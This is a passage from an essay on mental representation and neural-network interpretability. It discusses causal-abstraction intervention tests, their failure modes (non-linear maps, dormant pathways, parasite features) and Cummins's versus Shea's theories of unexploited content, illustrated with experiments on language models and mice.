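while AC is (1, 3).

McCoy and colleagues fitted equations of this form to the activations of several kinds of network, including seven large language models. When they replaced a network's activations with those from the equation, its behaviour hardly changed. They also edited an activation for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that "clever" described the lawyer. The model then behaved as if the sentence had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

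According to the equation, this edit subtracts the combination of "clever" with its old role and adds its combination with the new one. Because only the arrangement of the words changes, the result is evidence against the idea that the model uses only a list of the words present. The result resembles that of the family tree experiment, in which a copied activation for "Eve" took over Beth's position in the tree.

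After the edit, it is still unclear whether the roles stand for positions in the sentence or for facts about the people it describes. In this example, changing which noun "clever" goes with also changes which person is clever, so both readings predict the same behaviour. Two sentences that describe the same situation with different grammar could help to separate them, such as "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" and "the lawyer got help from the clever doctor". The doctor is the subject of only the first. If the model used the same role vector for the doctor in both sentences, the roles would seem to follow the situation more than the grammar.

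Edits of this kind would also be a good test of curved structures, such as Llama's circle of months, which the model doesn't seem to use for calendar questions.

### Place cells in mice

Researchers can now do comparable experiments on animals. In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) trained mice to run along a two-metre virtual track. To get sugar water, a mouse had to stop in a particular zone, wait three seconds and lick at least three times. If it licked too often elsewhere or ran to the end of the track, it got nothing.

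The mice had genetically modified neurons that light could activate. Robinson and colleagues first recorded which cells fired at which places on the track. They then activated selected cells for about a second as a mouse passed a point in the middle, before it reached the reward zone.

Activating place cells for the reward zone made the mice lick more where the activation occurred, as if they had already reached the reward zone. Activating place cells for the start of the track made the mice run past the reward zone more often. Activating cells that weren't place cells didn't increase licking, even though more neurons responded in those sessions, so general excitement of the brain doesn't explain the effect.

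The experiment shows causal sensitivity to individual place cells, and the mistakes are roughly what we would expect if the cells misrepresented where the mouse was. The mice lost rewards by licking too early or running too far, so the experiment is also evidence of success relevance. But the reward-zone cells normally fire when a mouse is slowing down and licking, while the start cells fire when it is running fast. The cells might therefore represent what to do next, or whether a reward is close, and not just a place. A task in which the mouse had to do different things in the same place would help distinguish these possibilities.

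Like the Othello edits, the stimulation changed individual states and did not test whether the animal used a relation between them. Testing that would take something like the experiment Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagined, in which researchers distort the links between place cells while each cell still fires in its usual place.

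## When an intervention test is too easy to pass

Before researchers can edit a disc on an internal board, they have to find the activations that stand for it. The Othello experiments used probes to find them. Another approach searches by intervention, trying different ways of dividing up a layer's activations until edits have the effects that a proposed algorithm predicts. This makes the test more general but easier to pass, because a flexible enough search can succeed with almost any algorithm.

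### Swapping states and counting matches

Researchers call this method causal abstraction. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain it in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a network that adds three numbers. They hypothesize, for example, that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third, and they choose a place in the network that might hold the first sum. They then run the network on a source input, 4, 5 and 6, and copy the state at that place into a run on a base input, 1, 2 and 3. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

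The score is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree:

accuracy = (1 / |X|²) Σ_b Σ_s [N(b, s) = A(b, s)].

X is the set of inputs, and N(b, s) is the network's output on base b after a swap from source s. A(b, s) is the algorithm's output after the same swap of its own variable. The square brackets equal 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. The score's full name is interchange intervention accuracy. When there are too many pairs to try, researchers test a random sample.

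A network can answer every question correctly and still get less than a perfect score on an intervention test. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, describe a network that receives *p* and *q*, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. One unit computes 0.45*p* + 0.05*q* and another computes 0.05*p* + 0.5*q*. The network answers "true" if they add up to more than 1, which gives the right answer for all four inputs.

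The hypothesis is that the first unit stores *p* and the second stores *q*. If we swap the first unit, the answer should be "true" whenever *p* is 1 in the source and *q* is 1 in the base. The table shows the four pairs that meet this condition.

| Source (*p*, *q*) | First unit | Base (*p*, *q*) | Second unit | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.50 | 1, 1 | 0.55 | 1.05 | True |
| 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0, 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | False |
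| 1, 0 | 0.45 | 1, 1 | 0.55 | 1.00 | False |
| 1, 0 | 0.45 | 0, 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | False |

Three of the 16 possible swaps fail for each of the two units, so the accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%. The swaps fail because each unit also holds a little information about the other input. After one step of training on a swap, the network scored 100% and still gave the right answers on ordinary inputs.

In most networks, no single unit holds a whole variable, so researchers use an alignment map. This is a function φ that translates a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which they assign to the algorithm's variables. To swap a variable, they apply φ to the activations from both runs, copy that variable's coordinates from the source to the base, and use the inverse of φ to turn the result back into an activation. The map has to be one-to-one for this inverse to exist.

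*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to adjust φ so that the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. In the original method, φ could only rotate the activation space.

### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

Suppose φ can be any one-to-one function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a map with a perfect score then exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

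1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts.
2. Different inputs lead to different states at every layer.
3. At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The network and the algorithm both solve the task, so they agree before any swap. Sutter and colleagues argue that the other assumptions are reasonable for language models. For instance, they prove that transformers with random starting weights almost surely represent different inputs differently.

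An invented example shows how the proof works. A network again computes whether *p* and *q* are both 1, and one of its layers has a different state for each input. Algorithm A stores *p* and then checks whether *p* and *q* are both 1. Algorithm B stores whether *p* and *q* are equal, then outputs "true" if they are equal and *q* is 1. Both algorithms always give the right answer.

Suppose φ maps the states for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 to the codes (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). Either number identifies the input, so the first can stand for whatever variable the algorithm stores. A swap replaces the base's first number with the source's, which produces mixed codes such as (3, 2).

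| Source | Base | Mixed code | Algorithm A predicts | Algorithm B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 01 | (3, 2) | True | False |
| 00 | 01 | (1, 2) | False | True |
| 11 | 01 | (4, 2) | True | True |
| 00 | 10 | (1, 3) | False | False |

No ordinary input produces a mixed code, so we can choose which activation each mixed code turns back into. We can make algorithm A pass by mapping (3, 2) to an unused activation for which the network answers "true", or make algorithm B pass by choosing one for which it answers "false". Such activations are easy to find because the network's output changes continuously, so any activation that clearly leads to "true" has infinitely many neighbours that do too.

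The general proof does the same thing with longer lists. The map computes the algorithm's answer and selects an activation that makes the network give that answer.

Newman's problem recurs here, in a test meant to avoid it. An unrestricted map matches the algorithm by construction, like the relation that Shea copied from the macaques' hierarchy. Newman found that a bare claim about structure establishes only how many things there are, and the second and fourth assumptions similarly require little more than enough distinct states and units. If a contrived map determines what each intervention does to the activations, the network responds as the algorithm predicts. This undermines the reason interventions seemed to help, which was that a network shouldn't respond to a contrived relation.

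### High scores without a working algorithm

The theorem doesn't show that gradient descent can find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tested this on several tasks. In one, a small network received four lists of numbers and had to determine whether the first two were equal if and only if the last two were. With linear maps, two plausible algorithms scored well in the early layers but much worse in the third. With non-linear maps, both scored almost perfectly in every layer. On networks with random weights, the most complex map still scored over 80%.

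Another task used sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and then picks one. Non-linear maps scored 100% when aligning this algorithm with language models that had random weights. They could also align it with two small trained models that had never learned the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The random models couldn't solve it, so the maps must have supplied much of the calculation.

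A third experiment used networks for which the right algorithm was largely known. Each input specified whether three statements, *a*, *b* and *c*, were true or false, and the network had to compute "*a* and *b*, or *b* and *c*". One algorithm works out "*a* and *b*" and "*b* and *c*" separately. The other works out "*a* or *c*" and combines it with *b*. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks on swaps so that their second layer would follow a particular algorithm, then tested both algorithms at that layer.

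| Algorithm in training | Score with a linear map | Rival's score with a linear map | With a non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| "*a* and *b*", "*b* and *c*" | About 100% | About 75% | Almost no difference |
| *b*, "*a* or *c*" | About 100% | About 65% | Both about 100% |

This is the most worrying of the three results because these networks had learned to use one algorithm, and the more flexible test could no longer show which one.

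### Restricting the map

One remedy is to allow only linear maps. The theorem doesn't apply to them, and using them identified the right algorithm in the third experiment. There is also reason to expect them to work. Each later layer begins by multiplying activations by weights and adding the results, so the next layer can directly read any property that a linear map can isolate.

However, a network can also combine several steps to read a property that no linear map isolates. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that stored sequences in a clearly non-linear way, but reports no known pretrained large language model in which a non-linear representation served as a variable. A network's representation of the Othello board seemed non-linear until Nanda found that it recorded pieces as "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white.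 A non-linear map is thus sometimes, but not always, a sign that researchers are looking for the wrong property.

Researchers could instead allow any map but penalize complex ones. When Sutter and colleagues followed a model with 410 million parameters through training, it began to learn the names task after about 3,000 steps. The scores of linear maps rose roughly as the model improved, while a complex map did almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that the linear maps were tracking what the model had learned, but say they can't justify it formally. Researchers had the same debate about probes and never agreed on how to weigh accuracy against complexity.

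Tests on new inputs catch some contrived maps. In the main experiment with names, the new test sentences reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues tested with different names, even complex maps failed on the random model, while a non-linear map still scored 100% on the trained one.

But such tests don't catch every contrived map. The numbers in the equality task's lists came from a continuous range, so the test inputs were almost certainly new, and the random networks still did well. A map that has learned to compare two lists can do so with lists it has never processed. A map that passes on new inputs therefore contains a general rule, but the network itself may not use that rule.

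Shea's theory excludes contrived relations in a different way, by requiring that the relation among the vehicles exist independently of how later processing reacts to them. The map in the proof goes against the purpose of this rule, because its activations are chosen by the outputs they lead to. Allowing only linear maps partly enforces the rule, since it limits the candidates before anyone looks at the outputs. But distributed alignment search still chooses among the linear maps by their effects on the output.

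Shea's requirement has the better rationale, because a relation that consists only of successful reactions can't help explain why those reactions succeed. But it is hard to apply without a fuller account of systematic sensitivity. The linear restriction is easy to apply but rests on a guess about how networks store information. A more principled restriction would allow the relations that the network's later operations compute, such as a particular attention score. But researchers would then have to study those operations, and much of the swap test's appeal is that it doesn't require this.

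### Edits that open a dormant pathway

Even a rotation can give misleading results. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a network with three units, which take the values (*x*, 0, *x*) when the input is *x*. The network outputs twice the second unit plus the third, so its output equals *x*. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second could have an effect but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

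The table shows what happens when we copy something from a run on 5 into a run on 1.

| What we copy | The three units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The first unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The sum of the first two units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the edit raises the sum of the first two units from 1 to 5 and keeps their difference at 1. This sets the second unit to 2, a value it never has in a normal run. The edit has the same result as copying the third unit, although only the third unit normally carries the signal.

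Makelov and colleagues found what looks like the same effect in the language model GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. Earlier research had found that attention heads pass on information about which name comes first, and that one feed-forward block contributes little. Distributed alignment search still found a direction in that block that seemed to carry this information. The researchers compared it with a direction in the running total of activations that later layers read.

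| What they copied | Fall in the preference for the right name | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole block | −8% | 0% |
| The learned direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole running total | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The learned direction in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that can't affect the output | 127.5% | 63.1% |

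A fall of more than 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. When the researchers removed a part of the direction that has no effect by itself, most of the effect in the block disappeared, but most of the effect in the running total remained.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that activations from real inputs usually vary in some directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction can have a part that doesn't affect the output. They apply the removal test to the third unit of the small network and calculate that the output falls from 5 to 1.8, so by this test the genuine signal would count as an illusion too.

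Their figure depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than unit length. If we rescale it to unit length, copying along it gives 5 again, but so does copying along the sum of the first two units. With or without rescaling, the test doesn't single out the sum as the illusory direction.

Wu and colleagues also regard 4.2% as a failure to find anything, because GPT-2 gets over 90% of these sentences right. They note that the preference can fall by half without changing an answer, for example if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that consistently halves the preference still matters.

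The comparison with the whole block seems more informative than the removal test. If the block normally passed on the order of the names, replacing all of its activations should have had an effect at least roughly similar to that of editing the learned direction. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) makes the same comparison between learned edits and whole-state swaps. But it also notes that the direction Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine has a larger effect (140.7%) than the whole running total (123.6%). An edit can therefore have a larger effect than a whole-state swap without having opened a dormant pathway.

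Wu and colleagues are right that a dormant pathway is a real feature of a network. But on a theory based on exploitation, a pathway that is inactive in normal runs can't help to fix what the network's states represent, because it can't explain why the network succeeded in those runs.

### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) follow up the work on non-linear maps and show that the problem doesn't depend on directions with no effect. They consider two unrelated directions, both of which may have an effect in the network. Inputs differ along one, and moving along the other changes the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can combine the two so that the swap test succeeds, if the inputs form two tight enough groups. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

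The main example is carrying the one in two-digit addition. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry, but 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. If a model stores whether there is a carry in a variable, copying that variable's value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81.

Here is a simplified version of how a map could fake this. Let *d* be 1 if there is a carry and −1 if there isn't, and suppose that the model never uses *d* to work out the tens. Let *s* be a number that is 0 for ordinary sums, and suppose that raising it to 1 adds ten to the answer and lowering it to −1 subtracts ten. We choose the new coordinates

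*u* = *d* and *v* = *s* − ½*d*.

If we copy *u* from the source and keep *v* from the base, the new value of *s* is

*s*′ = *s*(base) + ½(*d*(source) − *d*(base)).

For the two sums above, this is 0 + ½(−1 − 1) = −1, so the answer falls from 91 to 81. A swap in the other direction raises 29 to 39, and a swap between two sums that both involve a carry changes nothing. The algorithm predicts all these results, although the model never uses *d* to calculate the tens.

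In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, rotations alone could not find the carry variable, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues could align it by adding a linear map of just two coordinates after the rotation. They then moved activations within those two dimensions. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but moving activations along the perpendicular diagonal added or subtracted ten from the model's answer. They also tested whether a subject is singular or plural, a feature they had reason to think was genuine. There, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the corresponding verbs.

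They also removed the two dimensions. The model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. This isn't conclusive, because models sometimes compensate for a missing part. But together with the geometry, it is good evidence that the model doesn't rely on these dimensions to carry the one.

In another model, Pythia-1B, the same kind of map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural. Nobody would propose this as a rule of English, so the result is unlikely to mislead anyone. The carry variable is more likely to mislead people because it belongs to a sensible algorithm and had already appeared in a benchmark for interpretability methods.

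### Edits outside the normal range

Swaps can also put a network into states that no input produces. In the network that checks whether *p* and *q* are both 1, one failed swap set the units to 0.45 and 0.50, a combination that never occurs naturally. The mixed codes in the proof must also become activations that no ordinary run produces.

According to Sutter, Yao and colleagues, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless departures from the normal range of representations, which involve only directions that don't affect behaviour, from pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways.

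Rejecting every edit that leaves the normal range would be too strict. To find out what one variable does, researchers have to change it separately from others that usually change with it, and this often creates new combinations. Othello-GPT's correct predictions for impossible boards were informative because the boards were new, so a list of responses to familiar boards would have had no entry for them.

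Staying within the range doesn't guarantee that an edit is sound, either. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that an edit along one learned direction is never longer than the difference between the two states it mixes, so it can open a dormant pathway without being unusually large. Sutter, Yao and colleagues add that a parasite feature may move an activation to a state the model does reach, but on other inputs. Researchers would need to check whether the model normally reaches that state on inputs like the one they are testing.

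### Several explanations that pass

Even a perfect score may not identify a single algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues summarise *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) as showing that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it.

Some of these explanations are compatible. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* found states that perfectly matched a variable for whether one word entails another, but could break them down further into states for the identities of the words, which is just a more detailed description. Wu and colleagues also accept more than one description of the same calculation in the small network with three units. They suggest that it copies its input in two ways, as if it computed *x* − *x* + *x*.

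Other explanations conflict with each other. Algorithms A and B, for example, predict different answers after the same swap of inputs. If each passes with its own map, at most one of the maps may reflect how the network normally works, and we can't tell which from the scores. Even a unique map could still be parasitic, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues point out.

Restricting the map also can't remove the ambiguity that comes from relabelling a network's inputs, states and outputs together. Causal abstraction usually takes the meanings of the inputs and outputs for granted.

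The same imperfect score can come from very different patterns of failure. Suppose an algorithm fits 80% of the inputs perfectly when researchers swap states among them, but every swap involving one of the other inputs fails. The overall accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. A different algorithm that fits every input moderately well could get the same score.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes sorting inputs into groups within which swaps work as the algorithm predicts, with the failures in a separate group. A classifier then learns to predict which group a new input belongs to. In a simple logic task, repeating the process helped improve the proposed algorithm. The method could reveal that a network uses an algorithm for only some inputs. But the groups still depend on the alignment map, so a map that is too flexible could make all the inputs appear to belong to one successful group.

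## Structure that is present but not used

On the theories considered so far, structure that plays no part in a system's success, such as a dormant pathway, can't help fix what the system represents. The philosopher Robert Cummins, who devised the car with the slit card, disagrees. He thinks a representation can have content that the system has never used and may be unable to use.

### Targets and contents

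Suppose someone sees a crumpled newspaper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* uses this example to distinguish the state in the person's brain from its content, "cat", and from the newspaper it is meant to represent, which Cummins calls the target.

Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, gives the example of a chess program that stores each position as a grid of letters, one for each piece. To evaluate a line of play, the program needs a grid for the position three moves ahead. Instead it builds a grid for a different position, a stalemate, so it rejects the line. The target is the position three moves ahead, because that is what the program needs to represent at this step. The content is the stalemate, and the error is the mismatch between the two.

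For Cummins, function determines a representation's target. If a program has a variable for the current position, any grid it stores there has the current position as its target, even if the grid shows some other position. Structure determines the content, because a representation represents whatever it is isomorphic to. The ring of four therefore represents the rooms, the seasons and Newman's society equally, but the rooms are its target only when the robot applies it to them. Cummins largely agrees with use-based theories about what fixes the target but disagrees with them about what fixes the content.

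He separates the two mainly because error would otherwise be hard to explain. In the chapters that begin with *More about Error*, he imagines someone who says that the program was really playing "schess", a game like chess in which rejecting that line was the right decision. If the program's use of a grid fixes the grid's content, any evidence that the program misrepresented the position is better evidence that we have misinterpreted the grid.

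Separating content from use also lets us distinguish bad information from bad reasoning. A misinformed Sherlock Holmes will name the wrong culprit even though he reasons flawlessly.

### How consumer theories allow for error

This argument works against a theory on which every actual use of a state helps to fix its content, but Millikan's theory appeals only to the uses that explain past success. In her *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, she argues that most of Cummins's distinction is already in her theory under other names. If the chess program's later steps were built to read each letter as a piece on the corresponding square, the faulty grid shows a stalemate, because one bad decision doesn't change how those steps were built to read it.

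Cummins replies that a less accurate system can be more successful. A field mouse that has to decide quickly may do better with a fast system that often mistakes crows for hawks than with a slow, accurate one. He argues that false alarms were then among the uses that helped the fast system to survive, so a theory based on adaptive use can't count them as errors. However, Cummins says that a false alarm wastes the mouse's time and energy. The fast system survived because it helped mice escape from hawks, despite also making them hide from crows, so the explanation of its past success still favours "hawk" as what it represents.

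Cummins's example of a trout is harder to assess. Light bends when it enters water, so an insect above the surface isn't where it appears to be. Suppose an insect 30 cm ahead looks 20 cm ahead, and the trout's jumping routine adds the missing 10 cm. Cummins would treat the trout's internal state as inaccurate but useful, since a state that gave the true distance would make this trout jump too far. A consumer theorist can say that the state already represents an insect 30 cm ahead, because it makes the trout jump 30 cm. We would need some reason besides the state's effect on the jump to insist that it represents 20 cm.

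Millikan makes a similar objection to the theory as a whole. On a suitable reading, the program's grid could represent any chess position, so its structure doesn't determine that it shows a stalemate. In the ring of four, suppose the robot is in the East room but enters state a, which normally occurs in the North room. The ring still matches the corridor under some mapping, and we can call the state wrong only if we have a rule under which state a stands for North.

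Cummins does sometimes refer to a "representational scheme", which could supply such a rule. But Millikan thinks this makes sense only if the system is designed to use that scheme. She finds it odd that, on his theory, a map can be correct even if it is upside down for its user and makes the user break down. Her objection seems right. Error does require a standard independent of what a system does on a particular occasion, but that standard can come from past use or design, not from structure alone.

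### Content that a system can't yet use

Even if consumer theories can explain error, they face another objection. Cummins distinguishes what a scheme of representation can express from what a particular system can do with it. Galileo drew diagrams in which one side of a figure stood for time and another for speed, so the area stood for the distance a body travelled. For steady acceleration from rest, the figure is a right triangle. A body that reaches 10 metres per second in four seconds travels ½ × 4 × 10 = 20 metres. If the acceleration varies, one side of the triangle becomes a curve. According to Cummins, the area still represented the distance, but mathematicians could not compare it with other areas using the standard geometry of the time.

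Psychologists disagree in a similar way about why young children get arithmetic word problems wrong. Followers of Jean Piaget think the children lack the representations they need, while their opponents think the children have adequate representations but can't yet use them. Cummins objects that a theory based on use makes it impossible even to state this disagreement.

Cummins and colleagues (*Representation and Unexploited Content*, 2006) call content that a system has but doesn't use "unexploited". They argue that cognitive science needs a theory that allows for such content, and that teleosemantics doesn't allow for it. The robot that gets home by following a list of responses has a ring that matches the corridor, but it doesn't use the ring. If it later learns to count steps round the ring, it seems natural to say that it has learned to use information it already had. But a theory based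 on past use seems to imply that the information appeared only when the robot began to use it.

Consumer theories can accept that something useful was there before the robot learned to use it. A robot whose ring ran a, c, b, d would not get home by counting, so the earlier match helps explain why the first robot could learn to. But a match can explain this without being content. On Shea's account, the match becomes exploitable only once later processing is sensitive to the relation among the states. Before that, we can call it *potentially* exploitable.

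| What the robot does | Status of the match | Does the ring represent the layout? Shea | Cummins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a list of responses | Potentially exploitable | No | Yes |
| Has a part that responds to steps round the ring, but doesn't yet use it to get home | Exploitable | No | Yes |
| Gets home by counting steps | Exploited | Yes | Yes |

The Galileo example also fits a consumer theory better than it first appears, because Galileo already used area to find distance in rectangles and triangles, and the same rule covers curved figures. The bees' code similarly covers a dance that no bee has performed. The diagrams would be a clearer case of unexploited content if someone drew them only to look up speeds and never considered their areas.

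Cummins's broad notion of content also makes the robot's learning harder to explain. On his view, the unused ring represented the four seasons as much as it represented the rooms. The ring helped the robot because it matched the corridor the robot had to travel round, and this explanation depends on the robot's task as well as on the ring's structure.

A similar problem arises for the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky's scheme of fillers and roles, which stores sentence structure in a network's activations. Cummins and his colleagues appealed to such schemes to explain how networks could deal systematically with related sentences. Yates (2012), in a review of Cummins's *The World in the Head*, objects that by Smolensky's own account the network can't respond to this structure, even though an outside function can recover it from the activations. If so, the structure can't explain what the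 network does. More recent edits by McCoy and colleagues suggest that some networks do respond to structure of this kind, so researchers have to test each case.

### Grids that language models fail to use

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, studied a possible case of structure that a model represents but does not use. They placed unrelated words on the squares of an invisible grid and gave language models a long list of words from a random walk between neighbouring squares. Earlier work had shown that a model's activations for the words gradually take on the arrangement of the grid. Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert in a given context if it plays no causal role in the model's response there.

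The experiments covered four models with publicly available weights: Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. The words were arranged in 4 × 4 or 5 × 5 grids, or in lines of 16 or 25. For lines, the models received randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring words instead of a continuous walk.

One of their measures of how well the activations match the layout is

E = Σ A*ᵢⱼ* |*hᵢ* − *hⱼ*|² / Σ |*hᵢ* − *hⱼ*|²,

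where *hᵢ* is the average activation for word *i*, and A*ᵢⱼ* is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise. A low value means that neighbours have similar activations. If four words in a row have activations at 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a number line, E is 3/20, or 0.15. If the middle two change places, it rises to 9/20, or 0.45. No probe is necessary, because this formula measures the arrangement directly.

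The first task was to continue the list with any word that could come next. The models did this reliably when the list was the start of their own reply, but struggled when it was in the user's message, which put a few formatting symbols between the list and the answer. Much longer lists didn't help. The activations matched the layout about equally well in both conditions, and if anything slightly better when the list was in the user's message.

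The models could succeed in the first condition without using the grid. A model could find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it, which must be a neighbour. The arrangement of the activations might then be a by-product even when the model answers correctly.

The second task required more than copying. After the list, the models received examples that followed a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two squares below it, and had to apply the same rule to a new word. They did poorly overall. Their best results were on the 4 × 4 grid, where they reached about 40% for moves of one or two squares.

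The models may have achieved even these results with little use of the grid. For moves of one square, a model that guessed any neighbour from the list would be right 33.3% of the time on that grid. For moves of two squares, only eight pairs exist, and the models received six of them as examples. Those examples use 12 of the 16 words and the question uses another, so a model that guessed among the three remaining words would also be right a third of the time.

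When Lepori and colleagues gave the models the coordinates of every word, accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75% on the 4 × 4 grid. The rule itself was therefore not the main difficulty. The models seem to fail between forming the arrangement and applying it.

However, Lepori and colleagues also found that when the same words appeared again in the examples, their activations matched the grid less well than they had in the list. The well-arranged states in the list were separate from the model's states at the examples. The model may have failed to use a good map, but it could also have failed to carry the map forward to the examples, where it was needed. Intervening on the states in the list could help show whether later processing responded to their arrangement at all, but the experiments relied on measurements of geometry and performance.

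Lepori and colleagues also tested four 2025 models that reason in writing before they answer (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models answered almost perfectly when they were given the coordinates. The researchers had no access to these models' activations, so the results don't show whether the models represented the grid without using it or didn't represent it at all.

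Cummins could say that the publicly available models represent the grid accurately but can't reason with those representations. This distinction is useful because it suggests improving what happens after the grid forms instead of the grid itself. Shea could make the same suggestion by calling the match potentially exploitable. He wouldn't have to conclude from one failure that the activations lack this content, since a rat's map keeps its content when the rat follows a smell instead. He would ask whether the arrangement helps explain the model's success at any of its tasks.

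It also would not matter that the words had never formed this particular grid before. A new grid could have content in the same way as a new bee dance if training favoured a general mechanism for arranging activations because the arrangements helped the model predict text. It would not have content if the arrangements were always a by-product.

### Adding a new reader

A probe that recovers each word's row and column doesn't change how the model answers. Researchers could instead train a new output layer to answer the two-square questions from the activations, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. If they used the new layer's answers from then on, the layer would be a consumer in the full sense, because it would be part of a system with a function.

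Success could show that the grid was there beforehand. If the activations give each word a row and a column, the layer can learn from a few examples to add two to the row, and then answer correctly for words it was not trained on. If someone shuffled the activations among the words, the layer would have to learn each pair separately. Comparing the two cases would help rule out that the new layer had done all the computation itself, as the most flexible alignment maps did on random networks. The test would be much less informative if training also changed the earlier layers, since they might have formed the grid during that training.

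On Cummins's view, the new layer reveals content that the activations already had. On Shea's view, the layer changes their content, because the larger system exploits a match that the old model didn't. The same activations can then differ in content because their readers differ, as with the two identical weekday rings, so the old model's failures and the new system's success can have different explanations.

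The views differ less about error. Suppose the activations for two words had been swapped from the start. If the old model never used the grid, its answers would be unchanged. Shea would say that the arrangement didn't misrepresent anything, because it had no content to be false. Cummins could say that it had the wrong content only if it also had a target, which would require some mechanism in the model to have the function of representing the layout. Once the new layer gives wrong answers about those two words, both Shea and Cummins can say that the grid misrepresents the words' positions in the layout.
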